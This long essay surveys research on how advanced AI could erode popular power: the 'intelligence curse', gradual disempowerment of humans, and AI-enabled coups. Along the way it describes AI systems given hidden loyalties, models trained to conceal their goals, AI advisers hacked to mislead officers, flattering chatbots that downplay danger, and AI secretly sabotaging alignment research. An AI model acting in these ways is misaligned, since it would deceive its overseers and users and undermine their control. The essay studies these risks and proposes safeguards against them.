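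An AI business is also easier to move than an oil field. A company can book its profits in a low-tax country and build its next data center somewhere else, so a government that depends on AI companies may have to keep them content. That government could end up neglecting its citizens because it is too weak to collect the tax revenue needed to look after them.

Most countries would face a different problem, because the leading AI companies belong to investors in a few places. If a country's workers lose their jobs to AI systems rented from abroad, its government loses taxes on wages and gains almost nothing in return. Oil producers were in roughly this position before they nationalized their oil industries, when, according to Andersen and Ross, oil did little to strengthen autocrats. Governments that lose wage taxes this way might still want to educate and protect their people but be unable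 to afford it. Drago and Laine raise the related problem that countries rich in AI are unlikely to extend their payments to non-citizens.

Private ownership matters inside the leading countries too. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), the political scientist Thad Dunning argued that oil can help democracy in unequal countries, because a government with its own oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. AI income, by contrast, starts out in private hands, so a government that wants to share it has to take it from some of the richest people in the country. Acemoglu and Robinson expect elites to resist democracy most in that situation.

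### Could voters or shareholders break the curse?

Drago and Laine accept that voters in a strong democracy could insist on a share of AI income, and they suggest a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. They doubt that such arrangements would last by themselves. One reason is that Walter Scheidel found in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large reductions in inequality came from total war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate policy. His finding is a stronger reason to doubt that people will be equal than to doubt that they will get decent support, since a country can keep everyone comfortable while its rich get richer.

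Their other reason is competition between states. A country that taxes AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that reinvests everything. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue more generally in *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) that states have to adopt whatever internal structure lets them survive against rivals, even if their people suffer.

How much this matters depends on the rate of growth. Suppose one country grows by 30 percent a year, the rate that Davidson called explosive, while its rival diverts a sixth of its investment to its citizens and grows by 25 percent. After ten years, the generous country's economy would be about a third smaller than its rival's. With growth of 3 and 2.5 percent, the gap would be only about 5 percent. At the faster rates, though, the generous country would be nine times as rich as when it started, so falling behind would be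 dangerous mainly if the other country were hostile.

A commenter under the announcement thought that economic pressures act too slowly to deserve priority, and that the use of AI for coups, propaganda and lobbying is more likely to end popular control. The authors replied that selection works faster when technology changes faster, that its effects often appear suddenly in a crisis, as in the world wars, and that leaders who can see what the incentives favor will act before they are forced to. The commenter answered that these points apply at least as well to coups, which seems right.

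In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest that it may be too fatalistic to argue that support for people without valuable labor must be fragile. Nearly every developed country already makes large transfers to pensioners, the disabled and the destitute. Rich people pay the necessary taxes because other rich people's taxes fund a legal system that would punish them for cheating, and this arrangement could last indefinitely. Trammell and Ho concede, though, that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset it. Cash payments can shrink even where voters keep all their rights. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016, when oil revenue was low, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend.

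Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital itself. A basic income gives very little, because the owners keep the machines and the government sends out cash. A sovereign wealth fund makes the government a shareholder, so it can vote on how companies behave and collect dividends even if they relocate. Under "universal basic capital," citizens own shares personally. In the most extreme proposal, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a switch that could turn off some piece of valuable equipment. They admit that this sounds cartoonish, but it would give people without jobs something like the power to strike.

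Norway's sovereign wealth fund was worth over $300,000 per Norwegian when Drago and Laine wrote, so paying out 3 percent a year would give each person about $9,000. Even the most successful fund of this kind could not replace a wage unless AI made its assets far more valuable.

Spreading ownership once might not be enough either. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published at the end of 2025, Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a review of their essay, adds that fewer companies have gone public since 2021, which keeps ordinary savers out of many of the best investments. People may also sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, but many sold them for very little, and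 well-connected buyers acquired the companies. Rules against selling would help, but shareholders would still depend on courts to enforce their rights. A government that felt free to cancel a basic income might also cancel small shareholders' shares, unless large owners objected out of fear for their own property.

Another objection is that people will still want things from other people. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the speakers are amazed that wages still make up about 60 percent of income after the automation since the Industrial Revolution. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but nobody powerful will have an incentive to fund the school.

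That works for public schools but less well for customers with their own money. The owners of AI might pay generously for human nurses, cooks and musicians, who could then hire each other. If people overall spent a fifth of their income on work that only a human could do, wages would be roughly a fifth of all income. A 40 percent tax on those wages would bring the government 8 percent of national income, compared with 24 percent at today's wage share. The government would still have a reason to invest in people, but a much weaker one. No one knows what share of income people would spend on such work.

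### The remedies and Workshop Labs

Drago and Laine group their remedies under three verbs: avert, diffuse and democratize. Averting catastrophe means defending against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control. They want governments to fund these defenses on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program, and to require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. They want this partly because they fear that after a disaster, governments would put all advanced AI under a single authority, which could then stop depending on everyone else.

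Diffusing AI means favoring tools that make people more productive over systems that replace them. The essays describe this as a temporary approach. In April 2025 Drago and Laine used measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which implied that it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability. At the doubling time of 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026, the same progress would take a little over four years. Drago and Laine hope that people will use the time to acquire a stake in the AI economy, and they would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

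Later, each person would have AI agents that carry their knowledge and taste and earn money for them, and the state would tax those earnings as the person's income. This is more likely to repair the government's finances than to give it a reason to invest in its people. In the schooling example, the ruler would pay for education only if educating owners made their agents earn more; otherwise he would close the school and still collect the tax.

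Democratizing covers campaign finance and anti-corruption laws, faster courts and legislatures, and AI tools that show politicians in detail what voters want. Drago and Laine consider these reforms important but unstable on their own, because the incentives would keep working against them. They therefore make technology central to their plan.

It is also the judgment in which they have a commercial interest, because their company, Workshop Labs, works on the personal side of the diffusion plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), a podcast interview, introduces Drago as the company's co-founder and covers how it protects privacy. The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, which carried the same interview, mentions designs that keep users in control of their data. The idea follows from the essays. If an AI company can train on what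 a skilled worker knows, it can sell that skill without the worker, so people should keep that knowledge in models they control.

The founders stand to gain if customers and investors accept this reasoning, and the series ends by urging venture capitalists to "fund projects and products that will keep humans in charge." That interest gives little reason to doubt their diagnosis, which they published under their own names and defended in public, but more reason to be careful with their claim that laws and institutions are not enough without new products. The much larger start-up Thinking Machines also says it is building tools that work with people rather than aiming at full automation, according to Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026).

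Both companies depend on human judgment remaining worth paying for. Once a personal model has learned most of what its owner knows, it may work without the owner. The owner would then be living off a small amount of capital and competing with people who own much more.

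## How could people lose influence without anyone seizing power?

In Drago and Laine's account, rulers and executives neglect people because they benefit from doing so. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even those rulers and executives could eventually lose control, although nobody plots against them and the AI systems mostly do what their developers want. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released the paper in January 2025 and published a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later that year, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments.

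### Explicit and implicit control

People control an institution explicitly when they vote, sue it or take their business elsewhere. They also implicitly control any institution that depends on them, because it cannot go far beyond what its staff, taxpayers or soldiers will tolerate.

Voters can elect a council that changes a city's housing benefit rules, and applicants can appeal decisions. The office that pays the benefits also depends on clerks, some of whom know the applicants and will bend a rule before they let it put a family on the street. If AI processes the claims, voters and applicants keep their formal powers, but the office no longer has clerks who might bend a rule.

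Explicit control, such as voting, may not be enough for people to keep their influence. Voters choose between a few parties every few years, and that choice cannot settle how a government office treats each case. Staff who share most of the public's values have always made those decisions.

AI systems may also pursue an institution's goals more single-mindedly than people do. If the council tells the system to reduce spending per claim, the system could do so by rejecting the kinds of applicants who rarely appeal. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar problems throughout society, because goals such as profit and electoral success only partly match people's welfare.

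In *Gradual disempowerment*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours describes how leaders could lose control to AI without ever deciding to give it up. In this scenario, the first firms and politicians to rely on AI do well, so their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. Each step toward relying on AI makes sense to the people who take it, because they would otherwise lose to a competitor.

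### The economy, culture and the state

In the economy, the process might start with a pension fund that lets AI choose its investments because the returns are better. The AI puts the savings into companies that AI also manages, and these companies trade more and more with each other, in chips, power and data. People still own shares and go shopping, but their purchases make up a shrinking part of companies' revenue, so companies respond less to what people want.

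People could lose influence this way while getting richer. In a hypothetical example, they start with all of the economy's income, and their income then doubles while the economy grows twentyfold. They now have a tenth of the total. They are better off if prices hold steady, but if automated industry bids up the price of land and electricity fivefold, their income buys only 40 percent as much of either as before.

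In culture, a media company might use AI to make its shows harder to stop watching. Viewers' tastes adapt to what they watch, and techniques that hold their attention can also sway their votes. Kulveit and colleagues add that beliefs harmful to their followers have tended to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members before the Civil War and have almost none today. But a belief that AI systems write about, perform and pass on does not need its human followers to be healthy or numerous, so a culture could become much worse for people and still spread.

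Kulveit and colleagues imagine a government in which politicians nominally make the decisions but rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what the law is. Suppose a pension law grows to 50,000 pages because AI can easily apply a law that long. A minister who wants to change it has to ask the same AI systems what the change would break. Officials may come to see human decisions as inefficient or a security risk. By then the state would also need fewer taxpayers and soldiers, so citizens would have less bargaining power.

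### How a loss in one area spreads

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit compares common answers to this argument to a shell game, because each is reasonable by itself but moves the burden onto another system that is also coming to rely less on people. Many people answer that the government can tax the economy if it stops serving people, that public opinion can force a failing government to act, and that people with money can pay for better media.

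Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in others. Companies run by AI could use their profits to lobby for a law giving AI systems the right to own property, and to pay for films and chatbots that make the idea seem fair. Voters who have grown fond of their chatbots might then support the law, which would give the AI economy more money to spend on lobbying and culture.

Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2021 report on explosive growth, asked why the economy, culture and the state would not keep each other on course, given that they serve people tolerably well now. They have often done so, as when nineteenth-century reformers used newspapers and parliaments to restrain industrial employers. But newspapers then needed human readers, and governments needed workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a change that would weaken all these checks at about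 the same time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a loss of influence is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. People under a dictator may have almost no influence, yet many dictatorships have ended when soldiers or workers stopped cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss they describe effectively irreversible. People who wanted to undo it would have to work through institutions they no longer controlled, and they would depend on the same AI systems for food, energy and defense. A country that went back to human workers would also fall behind other countries. These obstacles would make recovery very difficult and are a good reason to expect few attempts, but they do not show that none could succeed.

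### Earlier versions of the idea

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar decline in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, and much of what they care about is hard to measure. A police force that uses it to improve crime statistics might reduce reported crimes without reducing actual crime. As such systems take over more of society, Christiano argued, human judgment would have less and less effect on society's direction.

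In 2021 Andrew Critch, a researcher in the same field, imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade with each other too fast for anyone to follow. Every company makes a profit and people enjoy cheap goods at first, but together the companies use up resources that humans need to live. Critch argued that making each AI system obey its own company would not prevent this.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms add up. In her main scenario, as summarized in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights make society less resilient until it collapses. Kulveit and colleagues fear an outcome that doesn't require collapse, in which society could be productive and orderly but people no longer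 affect how it runs. Unlike their three predecessors, they also explain why institutions have served people until now and why that reason could disappear.

### Would loyal AI systems warn people?

Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the argument works for most people but not for everyone. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, these leaders will have truthful AI advisers who can warn them before they lose control, and they are few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

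Kulveit replied that a few dozen people don't really control large institutions. The person at the top often serves the institution, and Kulveit expects its AI systems to do the same. A government's AI could obey the president personally, but this would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. Or the AI could serve the state in general, in which case human officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. He compared these officials to the British monarch, who can neither set nor spend the taxes collected in the monarch's name.

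A commenter pointed out that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne a generation later when he defied Parliament. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, though it is still a good example of formal power outlasting real power.

Davidson also asked why leaders who saw this coming would not change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Much depends on who has the authority to redirect the systems. Rules that stop a president from using the government's AI for personal ends would protect against a coup, but the same rules could make it harder for well-meaning leaders to correct the AI. Kulveit is right that this is a dilemma, but he has not shown that it is insoluble. An elected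 legislature could hold the authority that would be dangerous to give to one person.

Part of the disagreement is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument holds for AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but not for AI that pursues what humanity would want after careful reflection. Davidson thinks anything between good alignment and outright betrayal would be short-lived, because people would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make later ones better aligned. If they were secretly sabotaging the research, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. But he acknowledges that alignment may keep getting harder as AI becomes more capable, so that the research never catches up.

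Davidson's economic objection is stronger. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if AI systems do earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than half. Kulveit answered that property and taxes both depend on a state to enforce them, so people would rely on the state for more than they do now. Another reply, made on Kulveit's behalf, was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, and that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

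These replies explain how most people could lose their economic power, but the few who own AI companies would keep theirs. Davidson therefore seems right that the economic arguments alone make concentration of power the more likely result. Kulveit and colleagues need the cultural argument to show that the owners would lose power too.

Davidson doubts that argument too, because humans with money would decide which culture sells. Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture shapes them. He cited anonymous social media accounts whose operators have very little money but influence what some of the richest people in the world think. Davidson noted that people would still own the AI systems that produce the culture. Ownership limits the danger only if owners care what their systems promote, and many media owners today care mainly about what people click on.

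### Would people notice and push back?

Gradual disempowerment would be slow, so people would have time to study it. Davidson concludes that most work on it can wait until the problem is better understood and powerful AI can help, whereas a coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond. Karnofsky gave much the same reason in 2016 for worrying less about job loss.

Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues from sociology that people would resist. He finds that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, describe plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, and that the societies in their scenarios slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies react to what they expect. If enough depositors believe that a bank will fail, their withdrawals can make even a sound bank fail. Similarly, people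 who expect AI to make them powerless might organize, form alliances and fight over it well before it could do so. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity."

This objection is important because people who resisted early would do so while employers and armies still needed them, and they might win protections that they could no longer win later. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and some trends to reverse. This makes the outcome harder to predict in either direction, and he does not predict that early resistance would succeed.

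Davidson made the strongest case he could against his own optimism. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs of countries. Their products flatter users and play down the long-term danger because users like this. A minority pays for truthful AI, but everyone else takes its warnings as an attack on their status. The hundreds of officials, owners and senior staff who could stop the process distrust each other too much to agree. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubted that culture would change so drastically, partly because older generations would no longer die off.

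One of the paper's co-authors added that leaders might go along knowingly. Someone could accept AI taking over in a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then, and once some people accept such terms, others have to compete with them. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there is often no obviously fair way to do so.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether users like AI that undermines their judgment. The researchers used automated tools to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without exposing individual users' data. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or in which users handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the AI.

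Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and advice on when to send them, and seem to have sent the messages word for word. A few later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me."

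In a separate set of conversations, on which users had left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, particularly after May 2025. This is weak evidence of a trend in overall use, because the people who leave feedback may have changed over that period. Users gave a thumbs-up to these moderate or severe cases more often than to the average conversation. That finding matters more for Davidson's scenario, because a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse without meaning to.

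The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. It also concerns individuals, and a person who relies on a chatbot to write love letters can still vote and hold a job. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link to the larger argument. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI directly. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work no longer reflects what their human members value, important work could drift away from human values before AI takes anyone's job. The study does not test this. The paper lists its first two authors under Anthropic, and the other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

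### Would people die out, or only lose control?

The ICML title refers to existential risk, which in this literature includes both extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the two and notes that people could stay numerous and prosperous after losing control.

In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. He expects the process to happen by default even if AI systems obey their users, and he thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long. Most likely, an economy that doesn't need people would keep growing until it could outbid them for what they need to stay alive, including the land and electricity in the earlier illustration, and a government that had stopped serving them would not intervene.

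Davidson finds extinction harder to believe than loss of control, because people who saw their own deaths coming would try very hard to prevent them. In the bad future he imagines, most people survive in comfort while AI systems spend nearly all the world's resources on things no human cares about. His objection is reasonable, since even a small, selfish elite would want to survive. Kulveit and colleagues describe how extinction could happen, but their case for loss of control is considerably stronger.

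Losing control might not be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum announcement by Kulveit and colleagues, noted that economic growth has often reduced some group's relative power. The aristocracy, for example, lost influence in the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. Davidson thinks that well-aligned AI could govern better than people, whom he calls selfish, close-minded and incompetent. 80,000 Hours agrees that some such futures could be close to utopia, but worries that people would hand over power unintentionally, perhaps to systems with no conscious experience.

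Barnett's comparison also leaves out that the aristocrats' descendants became citizens of states that still needed their citizens. People who lost their influence to AI would have no group of needed citizens to join.

### Measuring the loss and preventing it

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how much influence people and AI have over the economy, culture and politics, and to agree in advance on warning signs. Possible measures include AI's share of national output and the complexity of legislation, a sign of whether people can still follow it. It is hard to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. A doctor who uses AI to check her diagnoses and one who signs whatever it suggests look the same in adoption statistics. The same limitation applies to an index of 21 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about how quickly society will adopt AI through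 2030.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure for one person who relies on an AI adviser:

Dis = V(alone) − E[V(with adviser)]

Here V(alone) is what the person could have achieved at the outset without the adviser, and E[V(with adviser)] is what they can expect to achieve while relying on it, both judged by the goals they had at the start. If, for illustration, someone could have reached 10 alone and the adviser helps them reach 12, the index is −2 and they have gained. If it steers them to 7, the index is 3. In this model, as the adviser's influence grows, people could also achieve less by ignoring it, even if their goals never change.

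The model leaves changes in the goals themselves for later work. Those changes are central to the cultural argument, so the formula misses the part of gradual disempowerment that is hardest to notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that the idea still needs a clear formal definition, even for military systems alone.

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies including laws that require human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, and cultural norms that favor human agency. They also suggest AI delegates to represent people against other AI systems, and call for research on "ecosystem alignment," which means keeping a whole society of people and AI systems in line with human values. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), which discusses their warning among others, favors adapting existing liberal institutions over inventing radical new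 ones.

Most of these measures require some sacrifice, so the competition between states that MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe could discourage countries from adopting them. MacInnes spoke on that subject at a July 2025 workshop, and Liam Patell of GovAI responded in the next talk. According to Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Patell used game theory to show that if there are only two states, there is a stable outcome in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. That is encouraging if the United States and China stay far ahead of everyone else, but the result could stop holding once a third state catches up.

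Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organized the *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). Duvenaud left thinking that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible future in which human interests survive AGI. He wrote that the best available plan was still basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold." He also wished he had pressed the speakers for more precise predictions. When Kulveit and colleagues announced Duvenaud's own paper, a commenter had similarly asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

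One of the co-authors has since published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, and thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. The workshops have also continued. The draft program in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, for a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, included the economist Anton Korinek on transformative AI. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* invited political scientists and sociologists to Berkeley in May 2026. The first theme listed was political economy, and the questions included how political systems could adapt to a world that no longer needs people.

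## How could AI help a small group seize power?

Tom Davidson doubts that a gradual, unplanned loss of influence would leave everyone without power, and he worries more about people who would take power on purpose. By 2025 he was working at Forethought, a research organization that hopes to be a successor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They are most concerned about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

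The premise of this research is that even dictators need other people's cooperation. On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, so 190 lawmakers were able to meet and vote against martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave some credit for the vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out orders half-heartedly. Robots built to obey the president might have sealed the building and prevented the vote.

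Davidson and colleagues consider AI far more capable than today's. It would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They also expect it to be plentiful. On the forecast they use, the largest AI company could perform 10^23 calculations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, each working almost five times as many hours a year as a person.

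The low end of that range equals about 5 million full-time employees, or a quarter of the roughly 20 million people who do research and development worldwide. The high end equals 50 billion. Davidson and colleagues think the high end is more plausible. They also claim that one project could soon do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. That would probably require the equivalent of well over 5 million employees.

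### Three risk factors

A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him, a trait Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. He could do this openly. In one of their scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander in chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

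A robot army loyal to the president might be legal in the United States. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson said that the Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but that he was not confident its text rules out such an army. Writing better instructions for the robots would also be hard, because in a constitutional crisis a court and a president may both claim to have the law on their side, and an AI system often has less information about what is going on than a human officer would.

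A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group above its users and the law. A system with a secret loyalty resembles one that deceives people to pursue its own goals, except that somebody put the loyalty there deliberately. A senior executive of an AI company would be in the best position to do this, particularly if AI had replaced the employees who might object. If the company's AI then helped develop later systems, the loyalty could spread to AI that governments and armies use.

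In experiments, researchers have already trained models to conceal their goals. Davidson and colleagues say this deception has so far been basic and easy to discover, but they do not know whether detection will keep up. Outside auditors would be at a disadvantage if the leading company had much better AI than they did.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that could help with a coup. One company might pull far ahead because its AI speeds up its research, or a government might merge all the leading projects into one. A chief executive or senior official could then reserve the best systems for himself on security grounds, leaving his opponents without equally good AI to help them stop him. Exclusive access would also worsen the other two risks, because a leader could ask the AI how to get loyal systems adopted, or use it to create secret loyalties that nobody else could find.

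### The routes to power

In a largely automated army, a military coup would depend on whom the robots obey, so singular loyalty is the obvious danger. A secret loyalty would give the same power to someone outside the chain of command. A group with exclusive access to much better hacking tools could take over the army's robots. The army would be especially vulnerable if it had designed most of its systems in a hurry with the same company's AI, because the systems might share flaws.

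The plotters might need only part of the army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. But a small force can hold a capital only if nobody stronger intervenes, as their third example shows. About 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in 1964 (Davidson and colleagues give 1963), but French troops restored him within two days.

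Someone who built a private force would need exclusive access to AI good enough to design and make weapons almost without human help, but would not need robots in the regular army. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its own research, earns trillions of dollars and fills factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build small drones, then uses the drones against key officials and officers. Until then, the company would have looked like an extremely successful manufacturer. Davidson and colleagues think this is more plausible than a company setting out to build weapons in secret.

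Filan asked why arms manufacturers do not already stage coups. Davidson knew of none that had, and suggested that manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons and that armies buy from several competing companies. Robots would make the soldiers unnecessary, and one dominant AI company might supply everything. Even so, he was unsure that a company could stage a coup, because a real automated army would probably consist of hundreds of different systems, and the military would already be checking them for foreign sabotage.

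Elected leaders can also remove the checks on their power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Political scientists call this process backsliding, or an executive coup once it is complete. Singular loyalty matters most here, because a president can openly claim that government AI ought to obey him. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A president could replace officials with cheap AI systems that investigate all his opponents for minor offenses, leaving no employees to refuse or talk to a journalist.

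Exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist would help such a president win elections and find loopholes in the constitution. Davidson thinks a president with a loyal robot army could manage without the strategist, since the strategy would be obvious. He is much less sure that good advice would be enough without loyal AI in the army or government.

### What happens to a coup when robots replace officers?

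The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side without fighting each other. Suppose 70 of 100 commanders prefer the existing government. The coup fails if they all expect the others to defend the government. But if they hear on the radio that the army has already changed sides, and nobody seems to be resisting, all 70 may go along with the coup.

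Plotters therefore try to make their victory look inevitable. The Soviet hard-liners of August 1991 had the defense minister and the head of the KGB with them, but state television showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and the coup collapsed in three days. Singh found that senior officers, who can most easily convince others that the army is behind them, succeeded in about two-thirds of their attempts, compared with less than a third for soldiers of the lowest ranks.

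The hardest part of a coup is convincing others to go along with it, and someone with robots that obeyed only them could skip that step. Robots that reliably obeyed the law would make a coup harder than it is now, because capturing the radio station would not change whom they obeyed. Singh argues that it would be a serious mistake to build robots that do nothing when people disagree about who is in charge, because this would help whoever acted first. Davidson thinks that if 10 percent of the robots were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing, the plotter would win.

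AI could also help plotters while humans still command the troops. Davidson and colleagues describe an army in which nearly everyone consults the same AI adviser. The plotters hack the adviser so that it tells every officer that the rest of the army supports the coup.

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's dataset, published in 2011, lists 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010. In 227 of them, about half, the plotters took power and held it for at least seven days. About two-thirds of the attempts took place in Africa and Latin America, and hardly any in rich democracies.

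Powell and Thyne's coup dataset includes only attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. It excludes presidents who abolish the checks on their own power, and it would exclude a company that attacked the state from outside, so it is a poor guide to how likely those two routes to power are.

Automation would probably reduce the number of attempted military coups, because fewer people would command troops, but an attempt by someone the robots obeyed would nearly always succeed. If attempts became ten times rarer and 90 percent of them succeeded, there would be less than a fifth as many successful coups as before. But a ruler with a loyal robot army would be much harder to remove than past military rulers, many of whom lost power in another coup.

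Rulers have long tried to protect themselves from their own armies, a practice called coup-proofing. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, and set up separate forces to balance the regular army. Erica De Bruin found in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) that such forces make coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new one makes an attempt more likely in the short run. Automation could provoke officers in the same way, because if they expected robots to replace them, they would have a reason to act while they still had troops.

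Caitlin Talmadge showed in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that coup-proofing also tends to make an army worse at fighting, because the ruler promotes loyal officers over able ones and restricts training. A ruler with dangerous neighbors may therefore accept a professional army that could refuse his orders. Robots could be both completely loyal and good at fighting, so he would no longer have to choose.

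Research on democratic erosion focuses less on soldiers. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) finds that classic coups have become rarer, while elected leaders often weaken the checks on their power through laws, courts and referendums. These leaders need judges, party colleagues and voters to go along. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik's *Democracy in America?* (2020) finds that only a small fraction of American voters put democratic principles ahead of their party or favorite policies when choosing a candidate.

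If this research is right, replacing officers would matter mostly at the end, when a leader had lost an election and needed force to stay in office. Replacing prosecutors, tax inspectors and election staff would matter much earlier. Voters could also help a leader reach the point of no return without any advanced AI. A leader who controls the legislature and the courts can change the law first, which is a problem for proposals that rely on AI to follow the law.

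### What companies and governments could do

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless want AI companies to train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass company security or create a secret loyalty. They recommend putting these rules in each company's model specification, which sets out how its AI should behave, and in its contracts with governments. Independent groups would then look for situations in which the AI breaks the rules. Other auditors would get access to the model's inner workings and training data to search for secret loyalties.

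The company's security would have to hold even against its own chief executive. Davidson and colleagues also want companies to record how people use the AI and review the records later, because in any single conversation, parts of a plot can look like ordinary lobbying or security work. To prevent exclusive access, companies would disclose what their AI can do and how they use their computing power, and share their best systems with several independent parties.

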